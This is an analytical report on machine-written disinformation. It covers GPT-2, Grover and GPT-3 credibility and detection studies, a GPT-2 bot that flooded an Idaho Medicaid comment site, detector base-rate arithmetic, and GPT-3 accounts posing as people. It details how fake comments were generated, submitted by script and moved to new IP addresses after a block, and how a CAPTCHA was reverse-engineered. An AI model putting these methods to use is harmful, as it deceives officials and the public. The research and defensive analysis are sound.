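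Of the people who read the real article, 83% called it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible machine-written version and 58% for the least credible. Because the groups were small, the 11-point gap between the real article and the most credible version has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. About a quarter of the people who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and a similar proportion of those who read the least credible version said the same.

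*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported the full study. OpenAI, Brundage's employer, gave the researchers early access to the larger models. They repeated the test with about 500 people for each of the two larger versions of GPT-2. Readers rated the chosen stories from those versions about as highly as the real Times article, and they rated one story from the 774-million-parameter version higher.

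Each story began with one or two paragraphs of real Times reporting, so readers may have been rating the journalist's opening as much as GPT-2's continuation. The experiment cannot separate the two because no one read the opening alone or followed by different text.

A propagandist could also write a false opening and paste part of a genuine article underneath, as long as the two fitted together. Delip Rao had said that people who make fake news mostly copy and paste. The genuine text did at least as well as GPT-2's in nearly every comparison here. GPT-2's advantage over copying is that its text is original. Kreps and colleagues mention plagiarism filters, which would catch a pasted article but not a newly generated one.

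### What hand-picking did to the result

Kreps and colleagues picked stories by hand to imitate a propagandist with good English and some time to spare. They looked for correct grammar, correct facts and a story that stayed on its subject. Their appendix describes one rejected story that called the North Korean leader "Kimi Jong Un" and then turned into a recipe, with the instruction "Melt a glorious Easter cake in French but not that green."

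Their filter was looser than this suggests. The appendix gives two more examples of the errors they were screening for, and both appear in stories that the respondents read. One story calls the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. The other explains DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. In the remaining story from the smallest model, an ambassador talks about "legitimate game-show celebrations" in connection with a nuclear test.

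More than half of the readers still found each of these stories credible. Some probably skimmed them or judged them by the opening paragraphs. This helps propagandists, since people skim real news too, but it makes the percentages a poor measure of how well GPT-2 wrote.

Choosing three stories from 20 means reading about seven drafts for each one used. At around 350 words a draft, that is roughly ten minutes of work, probably less than it takes to write a news story. A less selective operator could have used more of the 20.

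In October 2019 Kreps and McCain ran another experiment, this time without hand-picking the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models from the first sentence of the same Times article. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished last sentences, but did not reject any stories. About 200 people per model read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings together and rescaled the total to a score from 1 to 10.

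*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* gives the results of both experiments:

| GPT-2 version | Readers who found the hand-picked stories credible | Average score without hand-picking (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | about 75% | 6.91 |

A score of 6.91 means an average rating of almost exactly 3 out of 4 on each question, which for believability and accuracy meant "somewhat". The smallest of the three models averaged about 2.7. The difference between it and the 774-million-parameter model was statistically significant, but the difference between the two larger models was not. The largest model's advantage was mainly in its best stories, which 19 readers gave a perfect score, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

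Nobody rated the real article in this experiment, so the scores compare the models with each other but not with the Times. They also use a different scale from the earlier percentages, so subtracting one from the other does not measure the effect of hand-picking. Still, hand-picking clearly hides differences between models, because a patient editor can find a few good stories even in a weak model's output. So a bigger model is most useful to someone who wants to publish without an editor.

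### Why readers believed the stories

The researchers also asked people to explain their ratings. Many had noticed mistakes or missing sources but called the story credible anyway because the events seemed plausible. One reader of the largest model's text cited "Specifics and quotes", which GPT-2 had made up. Another found the story easy to believe because "All bets are off with Trump as president". Accuracy varied more between models than believability did but mattered less to readers' overall judgement, which helps to explain why the weaker model did not do worse.

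Some readers were more careful. One complained that a story from the smallest model made no sense because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written the story.

Readers' silence about machine authorship is weak evidence that they couldn't tell. The questionnaire had no question about who or what wrote the story, and few people in 2019 would have suspected a machine without a hint. Kreps and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people are largely unable to distinguish machine-written text from human text. Their data support a narrower claim, that people often find GPT-2's news stories believable when nobody has warned them that the text may be machine-written.

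### Partisans, warnings and opinions

In September 2019, Kreps and colleagues ran an experiment using news stories about the caravans of Central American migrants heading for the US border, a subject that, unlike North Korea, sharply divides Americans by party. They took one story each from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. The largest GPT-2 model wrote a new version of each story from its first sentence, and two people ranked 20 outputs to find the best.

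Each of the 1,506 respondents read one of nine texts, which was either an original story, a GPT-2 version, or the same GPT-2 version under a warning that it might contain false information, doctored images or AI-generated content. The texts did not name the outlets, but Democrats still found the Huffington Post's original the most credible, while Republicans found Fox's the most credible.

The warning made both Republicans and Democrats find the machine-written Huffington Post story less believable, but it didn't change Democrats' view of the machine-written Fox story, which they hardly believed in the first place. College graduates and people who read online news every day were more sceptical overall. The samples were drawn from Mechanical Turk workers, who were better educated than Americans in general, so the public might be somewhat easier to fool.

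Nobody read a real story with the warning on it, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning helped people spot false stories or just made them distrust any story that carried it. A platform that put such warnings on the wrong articles might reduce trust in real news as well.

After reading, respondents said whether they wanted more or less immigration and whether they supported a wall on the Mexican border. None of the stories changed their views on immigration. Republicans supported the wall and Democrats opposed it regardless of what they had read, even when they found the story credible.

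In their 2019 article, Kreps and McCain said they were testing whether GPT-2 could "sway opinion", but they gave results only for credibility and sharing. The opinion results they later published with Brundage showed little change, which undercuts that part of the article.

The real articles did not change readers' views on immigration either, so the result does not show that GPT-2 is less persuasive than a journalist. A single news story that was not written to persuade is unlikely to change such views. A later experiment with GPT-3 tested text that was meant to persuade.

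In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a Brookings commentary, Kreps and McCain gave another reason not to take too much comfort from the result. They wrote that the Internet Research Agency had aimed to entrench existing attitudes rather than change them, and that a flood of dubious stories might make citizens stop listening altogether. Both effects are possible, but a survey in which each person reads one story can hardly detect them. They also thought a real abuser would be more likely to imitate a fringe website than the Times. When they gave GPT-2 the headline and first sentence of an article from one such site, ZeroHedge, it reproduced the site's overheated style.

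### Propaganda rewritten by Grover

GPT-2 gives an operator little control over the story, and Grover, the fake-news generator, gives more. Its user supplies a headline, a publication, a date and the authors' names, and Grover writes an article to match. It can then write a new headline that suits the article better. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters and the same basic design as GPT-2, but its developers trained it only on news articles, using 120 GB of them.

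*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) compared real news and propaganda from known propaganda websites with versions of each written by the language model Grover. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each article for style, sense and overall trustworthiness, with 100 articles in each of the four groups. Grover's news scored lower than the real news, but its propaganda scored higher than the original propaganda. Average trustworthiness was 2.42 out of 3 for Grover's propaganda and 2.19 for the original, a statistically significant difference.

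Grover beat human writers on average, which GPT-2 had not done against the Times, but these human writers were easy to beat. Zellers and colleagues asked whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which they acknowledged was mostly a question of style. Propaganda sites often don't sound like trustworthy sources, and Grover was trained on articles from outlets that do. A competent journalist could presumably have made the same improvement.

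Grover's version also lost some of the content. Raters scored the original propaganda 2.85 out of 3 for how well the article matched its headline, and Grover's version 2.64. Some of the gain in trust may have come from dropping the claims that made the originals sound like propaganda. An overall trust score does not measure whether readers believed the intended lie, which is what a propagandist would want to know.

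Grover's ratings are better evidence that language models reduce the skill needed. Someone who can think of a false headline but can't write like a reporter could use Grover to write an article that sounds more professional than what propaganda sites were already publishing. Training the largest version cost about $25,000, and collecting the data cost another $10,000, but anyone who obtained a finished copy could avoid both costs.

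### Asking who wrote it

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues tested whether readers could tell generated news articles from real ones. They gave the model the titles and subtitles of 25 real articles and had it write articles of about 200 words. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. About 80 Americans then read a mix of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one.

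Readers judging whether a person or the full GPT-3 model had written a news article were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A comparison group identified articles from a deliberately bad model 86% of the time, so the task was possible and people were making some effort. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest GPT-3 model, which had 125 million parameters. It also varied by article, from 12% for a GPT-3 story about a split in the United Methodist Church to 61% for the one readers found easiest. When the researchers repeated the test with articles of around 500 words, accuracy on the full model was again about 52%.

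In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues ran a larger test outside OpenAI, with 780 Mechanical Turk workers. Each read five passages of a little over 100 words, some by people and some by either GPT-2 or GPT-3. The news passages continued the headline and first sentence of local stories too recent for the models to have copied from their training text. The researchers did not choose the best outputs, but they did replace 11 short stories that largely copied an example in the prompt.

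| Share of correct judgements | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Short stories | 62% | 48% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All passages | 57.9% | 49.9% |

Readers were slightly better than chance at telling GPT-2's news stories from real ones, and no better than chance with GPT-3's. They labelled 37% of the GPT-3 stories as machine-written, but also around a third of the real ones. They were no less sure with GPT-3, since about half of their answers for both models were that a story was "definitely" machine-written or real.

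Readers' explanations of their judgments suggest why they had trouble telling machine text from human text. Clark and colleagues examined 150 of these explanations and found nearly twice as many remarks about form, such as spelling and style, as about meaning. Language models make far fewer spelling mistakes than people do. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some taking bad grammar as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person.

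Clark and colleagues then tried to train 1,170 new participants. Some received advice about what to look for, some practised on three examples with the answers explained, and some compared pairs of human and machine texts. Practising on examples worked best but raised accuracy only to 55%, and for news the gain was about two percentage points.

Mechanical Turk workers are not the most careful readers, however. Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for the basic task and excluded almost a fifth of the participants for poor answers. *Release Strategies* cites an earlier study by Ippolito and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers did little better than chance, while university students who had first worked through several examples as a group did much better. Chance-level accuracy is a fair estimate for hurried readers, but not necessarily for editors or content moderators.

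Research from 2025 also found a wide gap between ordinary and experienced readers. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen had people chat by text with a person and a model at once for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a human character. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported that a majority vote of five frequent users misjudged only one of 300 articles. These users had learned to recognise words and constructions that models often use, which hardly anybody had the experience to do when GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared.

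### New compared with what?

In a test of authorship, readers who can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text can only guess, so their accuracy is 50%. Any fluent person can produce such a text by writing normally. When GPT-3 does the same, it passes as human as well as a troll farm's employees do, but no better, except perhaps than those whose English gives them away.

Unlike older template bots, GPT-2 could write many different stories from one opening sentence, if somebody weeded out the bad ones. A template bot can produce a believable sentence because a person wrote the phrases it uses. But it can't produce a story about a ship seized this morning until someone writes a template for it, and its second story will be nearly the same as its first.

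The prediction that foreign governments would no longer need a troll farm depends on cost, and none of these researchers timed or priced the work. Their results give a rough idea of how the work changed between the two models. Kreps and McCain kept three of 20 GPT-2 stories, so a person had to read about seven drafts for each one kept. Brown and colleagues let a program choose GPT-3's articles, and readers still could hardly tell them from real ones. An operator who needed only plausible short articles could avoid most of the reading and most of the wages for it.

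## Fake public comments: the Medicaid bot and detection

The news experiments supplied readers for each story, so they could not show whether anyone could get machine-written text into circulation. In October 2019 Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate studying government, tested this on a real government website. His bot used GPT-2 to write more than half of the public comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

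### A thousand comments about Idaho

A state needs a waiver to depart from Medicaid's federal rules, and the agency that runs the programme must invite public comments before granting one. Idaho wanted a waiver so that it could make some recipients report that they were working. Courts had already blocked similar plans in three states, where officials had failed to consider comments saying the plans defeated Medicaid's purpose. Comments on such plans could therefore carry some legal weight.

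Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on earlier waiver applications from 17 states. He removed duplicates and the stock phrases of letter-writing campaigns, then changed every state's name to Idaho, every major city to Boise and every governor to Idaho's Brad Little. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on the edited comments with free code that ran on Google's computers. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, just under half.

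A short program then opened the comment page, pasted in a comment, clicked "Finish", waited a random time and started again. Over four days the site accepted all 1,001 comments, which made up 55.3% of the 1,810 it received during the comment period. On the first working day after the period closed, Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments. He had put a short code at the end of each one so that officials could find it.

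Weiss used the 124-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released first because it was the weakest and seemed the least risky, although the better 774-million-parameter version and the Brown students' copy of the full model were already public. The small model was good enough because it only had to write up to 100 words on one subject, with thousands of examples to imitate and a person to discard the failures. Zelikman had predicted in February that GPT-2's lapses in logic would be hard to notice in a text as short as a comment, and Weiss's experiment supports this prediction. It also counts against using a model's size as a guide to its risk, since holding back the larger versions could not prevent a misuse that the smallest was capable of.

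Weiss put the cost at less than $100, not counting a survey he ran afterwards. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)*, that he was "a very novice coder". Reading 2,082 comments at ten seconds each would take about six hours, while writing 1,001 by hand at two minutes each would take 33. On those guesses, GPT-2 would have saved one person most of a working week. That is small next to the budgets of 2017, when the broadband industry's contractors charged $4.2 million. GPT-2 would save far more time in a campaign of a million comments, provided nobody had to read the drafts. Weiss suggested that software could sort them by checking for key words and spelling, but he didn't test this.

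He also didn't control which side the generated comments took. Most opposed the waiver, as most of the training comments had opposed earlier waivers, but some supported it. A paying client would want comments on only one side, which would require more sorting or one-sided training text.

### What the survey respondents saw

Weiss then recruited Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a bot or a human had written each of 20 comments, drawn from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 that other people had submitted. The 108 workers who passed a screening test were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

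Respondents correctly identified 31.11% of the bot's comments and 66.67% of the human ones, so they labelled about two-thirds of each kind "human". Nobody who saw the bot's comment from "a physician and health educator" realised it was fake. Respondents often mistook real comments for fakes because of typing errors, odd punctuation or, in a few cases, the words "[Insert Comment Here]", probably left over from a campaign's form.

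The survey may underestimate how well a careful official could spot bot comments. For the screening test, Weiss chose three bot comments that were obviously irrelevant or incoherent. These may have taught respondents to expect rambling from a bot, but Weiss had already removed the rambling comments from those he submitted. Respondents also spent an average of only 13.5 seconds on each comment.

Someone who read the whole file might have noticed repetition, too. Two of the bot comments that Weiss printed as examples open with the same sentence, which complains that the waiver "has problems as it is currently written". GPT-2 probably learned it from a letter-writing campaign. A respondent who saw 20 random comments would probably miss the repetition. A search for repeated phrases would find it, but would also flag every comment from a real citizen who had copied the same sentence.

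### Compared with a template bot

Weiss's study is the most direct comparison with the template bots of 2017, because the target was the same kind of website. GPT-2's advantage was that no two of its comments were the same, so a check for duplicates would not have removed them, and Kao's search patterns would have had no template to match.

But Weiss tested the comments only on people. He did not try Kao's other method, which groups comments by meaning, or any software for detecting machine-written text. The study is good evidence that GPT-2's comments could get past duplicate matching and hurried readers, but it does not show whether a determined investigator could have found them.

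Bots could already submit comments in volume. In 2017, cruder ones got millions accepted, many of them word-for-word copies, and the Medicaid site would presumably have taken 1,001 copies of a single sentence. On some sites, faking volume did not require text. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explained that the main federal comment site used to ask people who attached a file how many others their comment represented, and added whatever number they typed to the public count. Marcum and Haddad raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. The government removed the question in September 2026.

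Varying the text of fake comments helps only if officials would otherwise discount the copies, and American law gives them good reason to. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the relevant points in the comments on a proposed rule. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) pointed out that the Act does not require them to consider how many people made each point. An agency that receives 100,000 identical letters can group them and answer them once. A Brookings commentary on AI in rulemaking warned that more varied comments, which a language model can produce, would strain the software that does the grouping and slow down the agencies.

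Fake comments can also add false evidence. One of Weiss's comments was written as if by a "social worker for over 35 years", and others described sick children and lost jobs. An official who would ignore the number of comments on each side might take such testimony seriously. False testimony is not new, but GPT-2 could generate a different made-up witness for every comment.

Legal scholars who studied the problem were fairly calm about it. Balla and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, concluded that such comments "do not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". They had interviewed staff at several agencies in 2020, and knew of no evidence that fake comments had done widespread harm to particular rules or to rulemaking as a whole. Their conclusion fits the crude fakes of 2017 well. It is less reassuring about varied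 ones, because an agency that can't recognise them can't report what harm they did. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), the report on which the article draws, acknowledged that agencies may find it difficult to tell computer-generated comments from others. (ACUS is the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.)

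Officials may also pay more attention to the number of comments than the law requires. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted seven to five against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times article reprinted by Government Technology, reports that agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

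Despite that headline, it is not clear that AI wrote any of the comments. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick, the company behind the campaign, sells AI writing tools, but its chief executive denied using them for this campaign. The agency's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the comments. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not have shown whether the people named had agreed to send the comments.

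### Blocking the bot instead of judging the text

Weiss's main recommendation was that comment sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people can solve more easily than programs can. He also suggested sending each commenter a code by email or phone, which they would have to enter before the comment counted. Both measures obstruct automated submission whatever the comments say, so they would work equally well against a template bot. This suggests much of the weakness Weiss exploited was in the website and existed before GPT-2.

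A CAPTCHA would not necessarily have stopped an attack of Weiss's size. At 20 seconds per comment, one person could paste in 1,001 comments by hand in less than six hours. A million would take more than two years of full-time work, so CAPTCHAs are much better at preventing mass submissions than at keeping out fake comments. Weiss expected people to find ways around each new CAPTCHA, and acknowledged that the puzzles are hard for some people with disabilities.

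ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) recommended similar checks for agencies that run their own comment sites. It advised agencies to label or separate the comments they identified as computer-generated, and to note in the public file that they had done so. Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who edited the journal that published Weiss's study, told the Harvard Gazette that several groups in the federal government were making changes because of the study.

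### Software detectors in 2019

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes three kinds of software that OpenAI tested in 2019 for detecting GPT-2's text. The simplest counted words and pairs of words, and learned which were more common in machine-written text. Another used GPT-2 to measure how probable a text was, since a model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability. The most elaborate started with RoBERTa, a language model built for analysing text, and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of human and machine writing.

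Half of the test texts were written by humans and half by GPT-2, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The word counter's accuracy ranged from 74% to 97%, depending on the size of the GPT-2 model and the method used to choose words. The probability method, using the full model to calculate probabilities, was 83% to 85% accurate on text generated from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The RoBERTa detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's text. Text from larger models was generally harder to detect.

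The detectors did worse on short texts, which contain less evidence. Fine-tuning GPT-2 also made its text harder to catch, because the output then has patterns that the detector was not trained on. Weiss's comments were short and came from a fine-tuned model, but that model was the smallest version of GPT-2, whose text was the easiest to detect. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show how well a detector would have done in Idaho.

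People and software also miss different generated texts. Limiting GPT-2 to its most likely words produces text with fewer strange turns, which people find harder to spot, but leaves a statistical pattern that software can detect. A person and a program may therefore do better together than either alone.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built a tool called GLTR on that idea. For each word in a text, GLTR has a language model, such as the smallest GPT-2, rank all the words that could have come next. It colours the actual word green if it is among the ten most likely, yellow if it is in the rest of the top 100, red if it is in the rest of the top 1,000 and purple if it is less likely still. Machine-written text comes out mostly green and yellow. Red and purple words appeared about 2.4 times as often in human writing as in machine-written text.

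The researchers tried GLTR on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours and then, after a short tutorial, five with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

Three of every five texts were fake, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%. Without the tool, the students scored lower than that. Part of their improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used the tool in the second round. The students were also studying the subject, so ordinary readers might gain less from the tool's coloured words.

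The fakes included articles by Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated system for reporting local sports and elections, which wrote in very uniform sentences. Without the colours, students believed 68.6% of Heliograf's articles were real, but only 51.4% of GPT-2's. So formulaic writing can pass as human more easily than GPT-2's when people see one text at a time. But comparing many of the texts side by side, as Kao did, exposes the formula, and GPT-2's variety helps an attacker against that kind of check.

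### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

OpenAI's tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts. A real collection of comments may contain so few fakes that even an accurate detector would flag more human comments than fake ones.

Suppose that an agency receives a million comments and that a machine wrote 1% of them. That makes 10,000 machine-written comments and 990,000 human ones. A detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds catches 9,500 of the fakes, but it also flags 5% of the human comments, which is 49,500 people. If p is the share of comments that a machine wrote and a is the detector's accuracy on both kinds, the share of flagged comments that really are machine-written is

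pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

| | 95% accurate | 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written comments flagged | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Human comments flagged | 49,500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 91% |

At 95% accuracy, five out of six flagged comments were written by people. An agency that threw out every flagged comment would remove 9,500 fakes but also ignore nearly 50,000 citizens whose comments it is legally required to consider.

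If the same detector had been 95% accurate on Weiss's comments in Idaho, it would have caught about 951 of the 1,001 fakes and wrongly flagged about 40 of the 809 others, so 96% of its flags would have been correct. But an agency doesn't know in advance what share of its comments are fake.

A detector can still reveal a flood of fake comments even if it can't reliably identify individual ones. With no fakes, the 95% detector flags 5% of comments. With 1% fakes it flags 5.9%, a difference too small to rely on unless the agency knows the detector's error rate very precisely. With 55% fakes it flags more than half, an obvious increase. A detector that hardly ever flags human writing is useful even if it misses most fakes. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that Grover's detector caught only a small share of the text from fine-tuned GPT-2 models but almost never flagged human writing.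 *Release Strategies* said that flags on even one or two percent of an account's posts would then be grounds for suspicion.

### Accounts, addresses and timing

Social media companies did not depend on detectors of this kind in 2019. According to *Release Strategies*, the large platforms consistently emphasised signals outside the text when they publicly discussed fighting abuse. These signals included the internet addresses behind a group of accounts, the links between accounts and the timing of posts.

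Account behavior can reveal abuse that a text detector would miss. A troll farm's employees write their own text, so a detector of machine writing would not flag them, but they may still share addresses and post in shifts. Similarly, if a model imitated people perfectly, a text detector would find nothing, but a thousand accounts run from one office would look as odd as before. OpenAI found this somewhat reassuring, and expected that a change in how attackers produced their text would not be enough on its own to make large-scale abuse possible.

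The net neutrality comments of 2017 left many such traces. Balla and colleagues report that on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. A consulting firm found that about a third of all the comments came from temporary or disposable email domains. An investigator could have noticed both facts without reading the comments. A GPT-3 bot on Reddit was later detected because it posted so quickly.

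Weiss's only obstacle was of this kind. He sent his first 897 comments from a single internet address, at an average of one every five minutes for three days, before the address was blocked. He never learned whether the agency or a contractor was responsible. He sent the remaining 104 through 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble.

IP addresses are a weak defence on their own, and an agency that blocks them too eagerly will shut out people who share a connection, such as volunteers at a campaign office. Social media platforms can combine them with an account's age, friends and past behaviour. A site that asks only for a comment has none of that information, so OpenAI's reassurance is less convincing for public comments than for social media. The codes that Weiss proposed sending by email or phone would give officials some similar information by showing which comments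 shared an email address or phone number.

### Detection in 2026

The best detectors are now much better than those of 2019. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Only Pangram, a commercial product, could avoid wrongly flagging more than 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. The open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's 2025 summary of the study, which has the same title.

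Even with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detector would wrongly flag 4,950 of the million comments as fake. If it also caught all 10,000 fakes, about a third of its flags would be false.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the leading closed general-purpose models match purpose-built detectors of AI text and almost never mislabel human writing as AI-generated. One of these models cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. At Pangram's list price of five cents per 100 words, an agency could check a million 100-word comments for about $50,000, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

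*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors missed most machine-written text after another program had reworded it, and often flagged human text that an AI had only lightly edited. The second failure matters a great deal for public comments, because a citizen's sincere letter could be mistaken for a fake if a chatbot had tidied it up.

There is little sign so far of machine-written comments flooding ordinary proceedings. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that the institute had an AI model write, describes running the AI-text detector Pangram on all 144 comments in two recent proceedings. Pangram classed 91% as fully human and two comments as fully machine-written. If its error rate was 0.5%, about one false flag would be expected among 144 comments, so the true number could be lower. But the comments came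 mostly from companies and trade groups with detailed legal arguments. Floods are more likely in controversies that attract mass campaigns, which have become more common. Marcum and Paine counted an average of 1.52 million published comments a year on the main federal site between 2016 and 2025, up from about 279,000 a year in the previous eight years.

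## GPT-3 in use: accounts posing as people and recorded misuse

Weiss ran the Medicaid bot as a study and told officials about it afterwards. From the summer of 2020, other people posted GPT-3's text online without telling readers that a model had written it.

### Approved customers only

OpenAI (2020) announced GPT-3's API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta for approved customers. The first two months were free, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. When OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in late September, it reported having received tens of thousands of applications for the API.

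OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing its weights. The income would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such large models, and OpenAI could withdraw access from anyone who misused GPT-3. It listed harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, astroturfing and spam as grounds for withdrawing access.

Developers also had to pass a review before offering a GPT-3 product to the public. OpenAI asked who would use the product, how the developer would deal with misuse and how open-ended the product was. It thought products were easiest to abuse if they let people type any prompt and get large amounts of text back. It also set rate limits and quotas on how much text customers could generate, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

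Brown and colleagues listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of government processes as possible misuses in the GPT-3 paper. They thought a shortage of people who could write well enough limited many of these. Even so, they did not expect much abuse soon. OpenAI had monitored forums and found no successful use of language models by amateurs, and the threat analysts it consulted had seen no change in state-backed groups' activity. The analysts suspected that such groups might not find the models worth the investment, because nobody had shown that the models wrote much better than existing methods, and they were still difficult to steer.

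Brown and colleagues also thought that unreliable output would limit the size of an operation. They imagined a disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time. The chance that such a bot has posted at least one piece of nonsense after n posts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% after 10 posts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. Someone therefore still has to read everything before it goes out. The argument assumes that a bit of nonsense would do the operation real damage, and events on Reddit that autumn suggest that it often wouldn't.

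### A blog at the top of Hacker News

Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, applied for access to GPT-3 but did not wait for an answer. Porr found a PhD student who already had access and wrote a script for the student to run. Porr supplied a headline and an introduction, GPT-3 returned several complete versions of the post, and Porr pasted one into a blog under the name Adolos. Porr told MIT Technology Review that the first post took "maybe a couple of hours" from the idea to going viral, in an article that also appeared as MansBrand's *A college kid's fake, AI-generated blog fooled tens of thousands* (2020).

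That post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached number one in July 2020 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In a confession excerpted by REDEF, Porr said that the blog had drawn over 26,000 visitors and about 60 subscribers in two weeks, and that only one person had noticed that GPT-3 wrote it.

TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) gives good reasons to distrust the claim that Porr's GPT-3 blog fooled tens of thousands of people. The Hacker News discussion had 71 comments in 22 threads, and only one thread endorsed the post's argument. Most commenters wrote about their own struggles with productivity, and some argued about the title, which Porr had written. One gave advice on managing tasks but admitted they hadn't read the post yet. A visit to the blog shows only that somebody clicked on Porr's headline,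 and about one visitor in 430 subscribed.

The blog's other posts attracted little interest. In the archive of the blog, which Porr later renamed *Nothing but Words* (2020), the five posts from 26 July to 1 August have between one and six likes each.

Porr's count of one person also leaves out several Hacker News commenters who guessed that GPT-3 was the author. The Verge reported their guesses in *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts*, and said that other users downvoted them. Their suspicions did not expose the blog. Porr ended it on 3 August with a post titled "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics", and published a plainer confession elsewhere the same day, according to a passage from MIT Technology Review that Stephen Downes quoted.

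Nobody reported any harm. TechTalks objected to headlines that called the blog fake, since Porr had used an ordinary pen name and had not spread misinformation. This defense is a little too generous, because in one post the author recalls serving in a Marines boot camp, an experience GPT-3 made up. Believing this in a self-help article would do a reader little harm. Porr had picked self-help because GPT-3 was better at emotional language than at logic, so the blog is weak evidence of how well the model would have done on a subject where readers check the facts.

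The blog is also weak evidence of added capability. Porr could have written a self-help post without GPT-3 in an hour or two, and the post probably reached the top of the forum more because of its title and topic than its prose. TechTalks suspected that Porr had done some of the writing, partly because one post mentions the blog itself. GPT-3 was trained on a great many blogs and could easily have produced such a sentence. But Porr had not published the prompts and settings, so nobody could rerun them to check.

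### Six paragraphs within a minute

Around the start of October 2020, readers noticed an account called thegentlemetre on AskReddit, a question-and-answer section of Reddit with more than 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that it had been posting about once a minute for over a week. At that pace it would have made about 10,000 posts in a week, but both The Next Web and Gizmodo mention hundreds. Unless most of its posts had been deleted, the account probably posted in bursts.

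The account's speed exposed it as a bot. Some replies appeared within a minute of the question and ran to six paragraphs. One that The Next Web reprinted is about 200 words long and would take a person five minutes to type at 40 words a minute. Cuthbertson (2020) reported in *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* that a Reddit user had asked how anyone could write so many long, deep posts so quickly. Some of the posts reminded Philip Winston, a software engineer, of GPT-3, and he said so on a Reddit forum about the model.

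Another user, Wiskkey, noticed that the replies had the same structure as those of Philosopher AI, an app that used GPT-3. One reply included the label "Phil. AI:" twice. Wiskkey told the app's developer, Murat Ayfer, who confirmed that the replies came from the app. Ayfer told Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered the iPhone version to get round its CAPTCHA. The person's identity and motive never became public.

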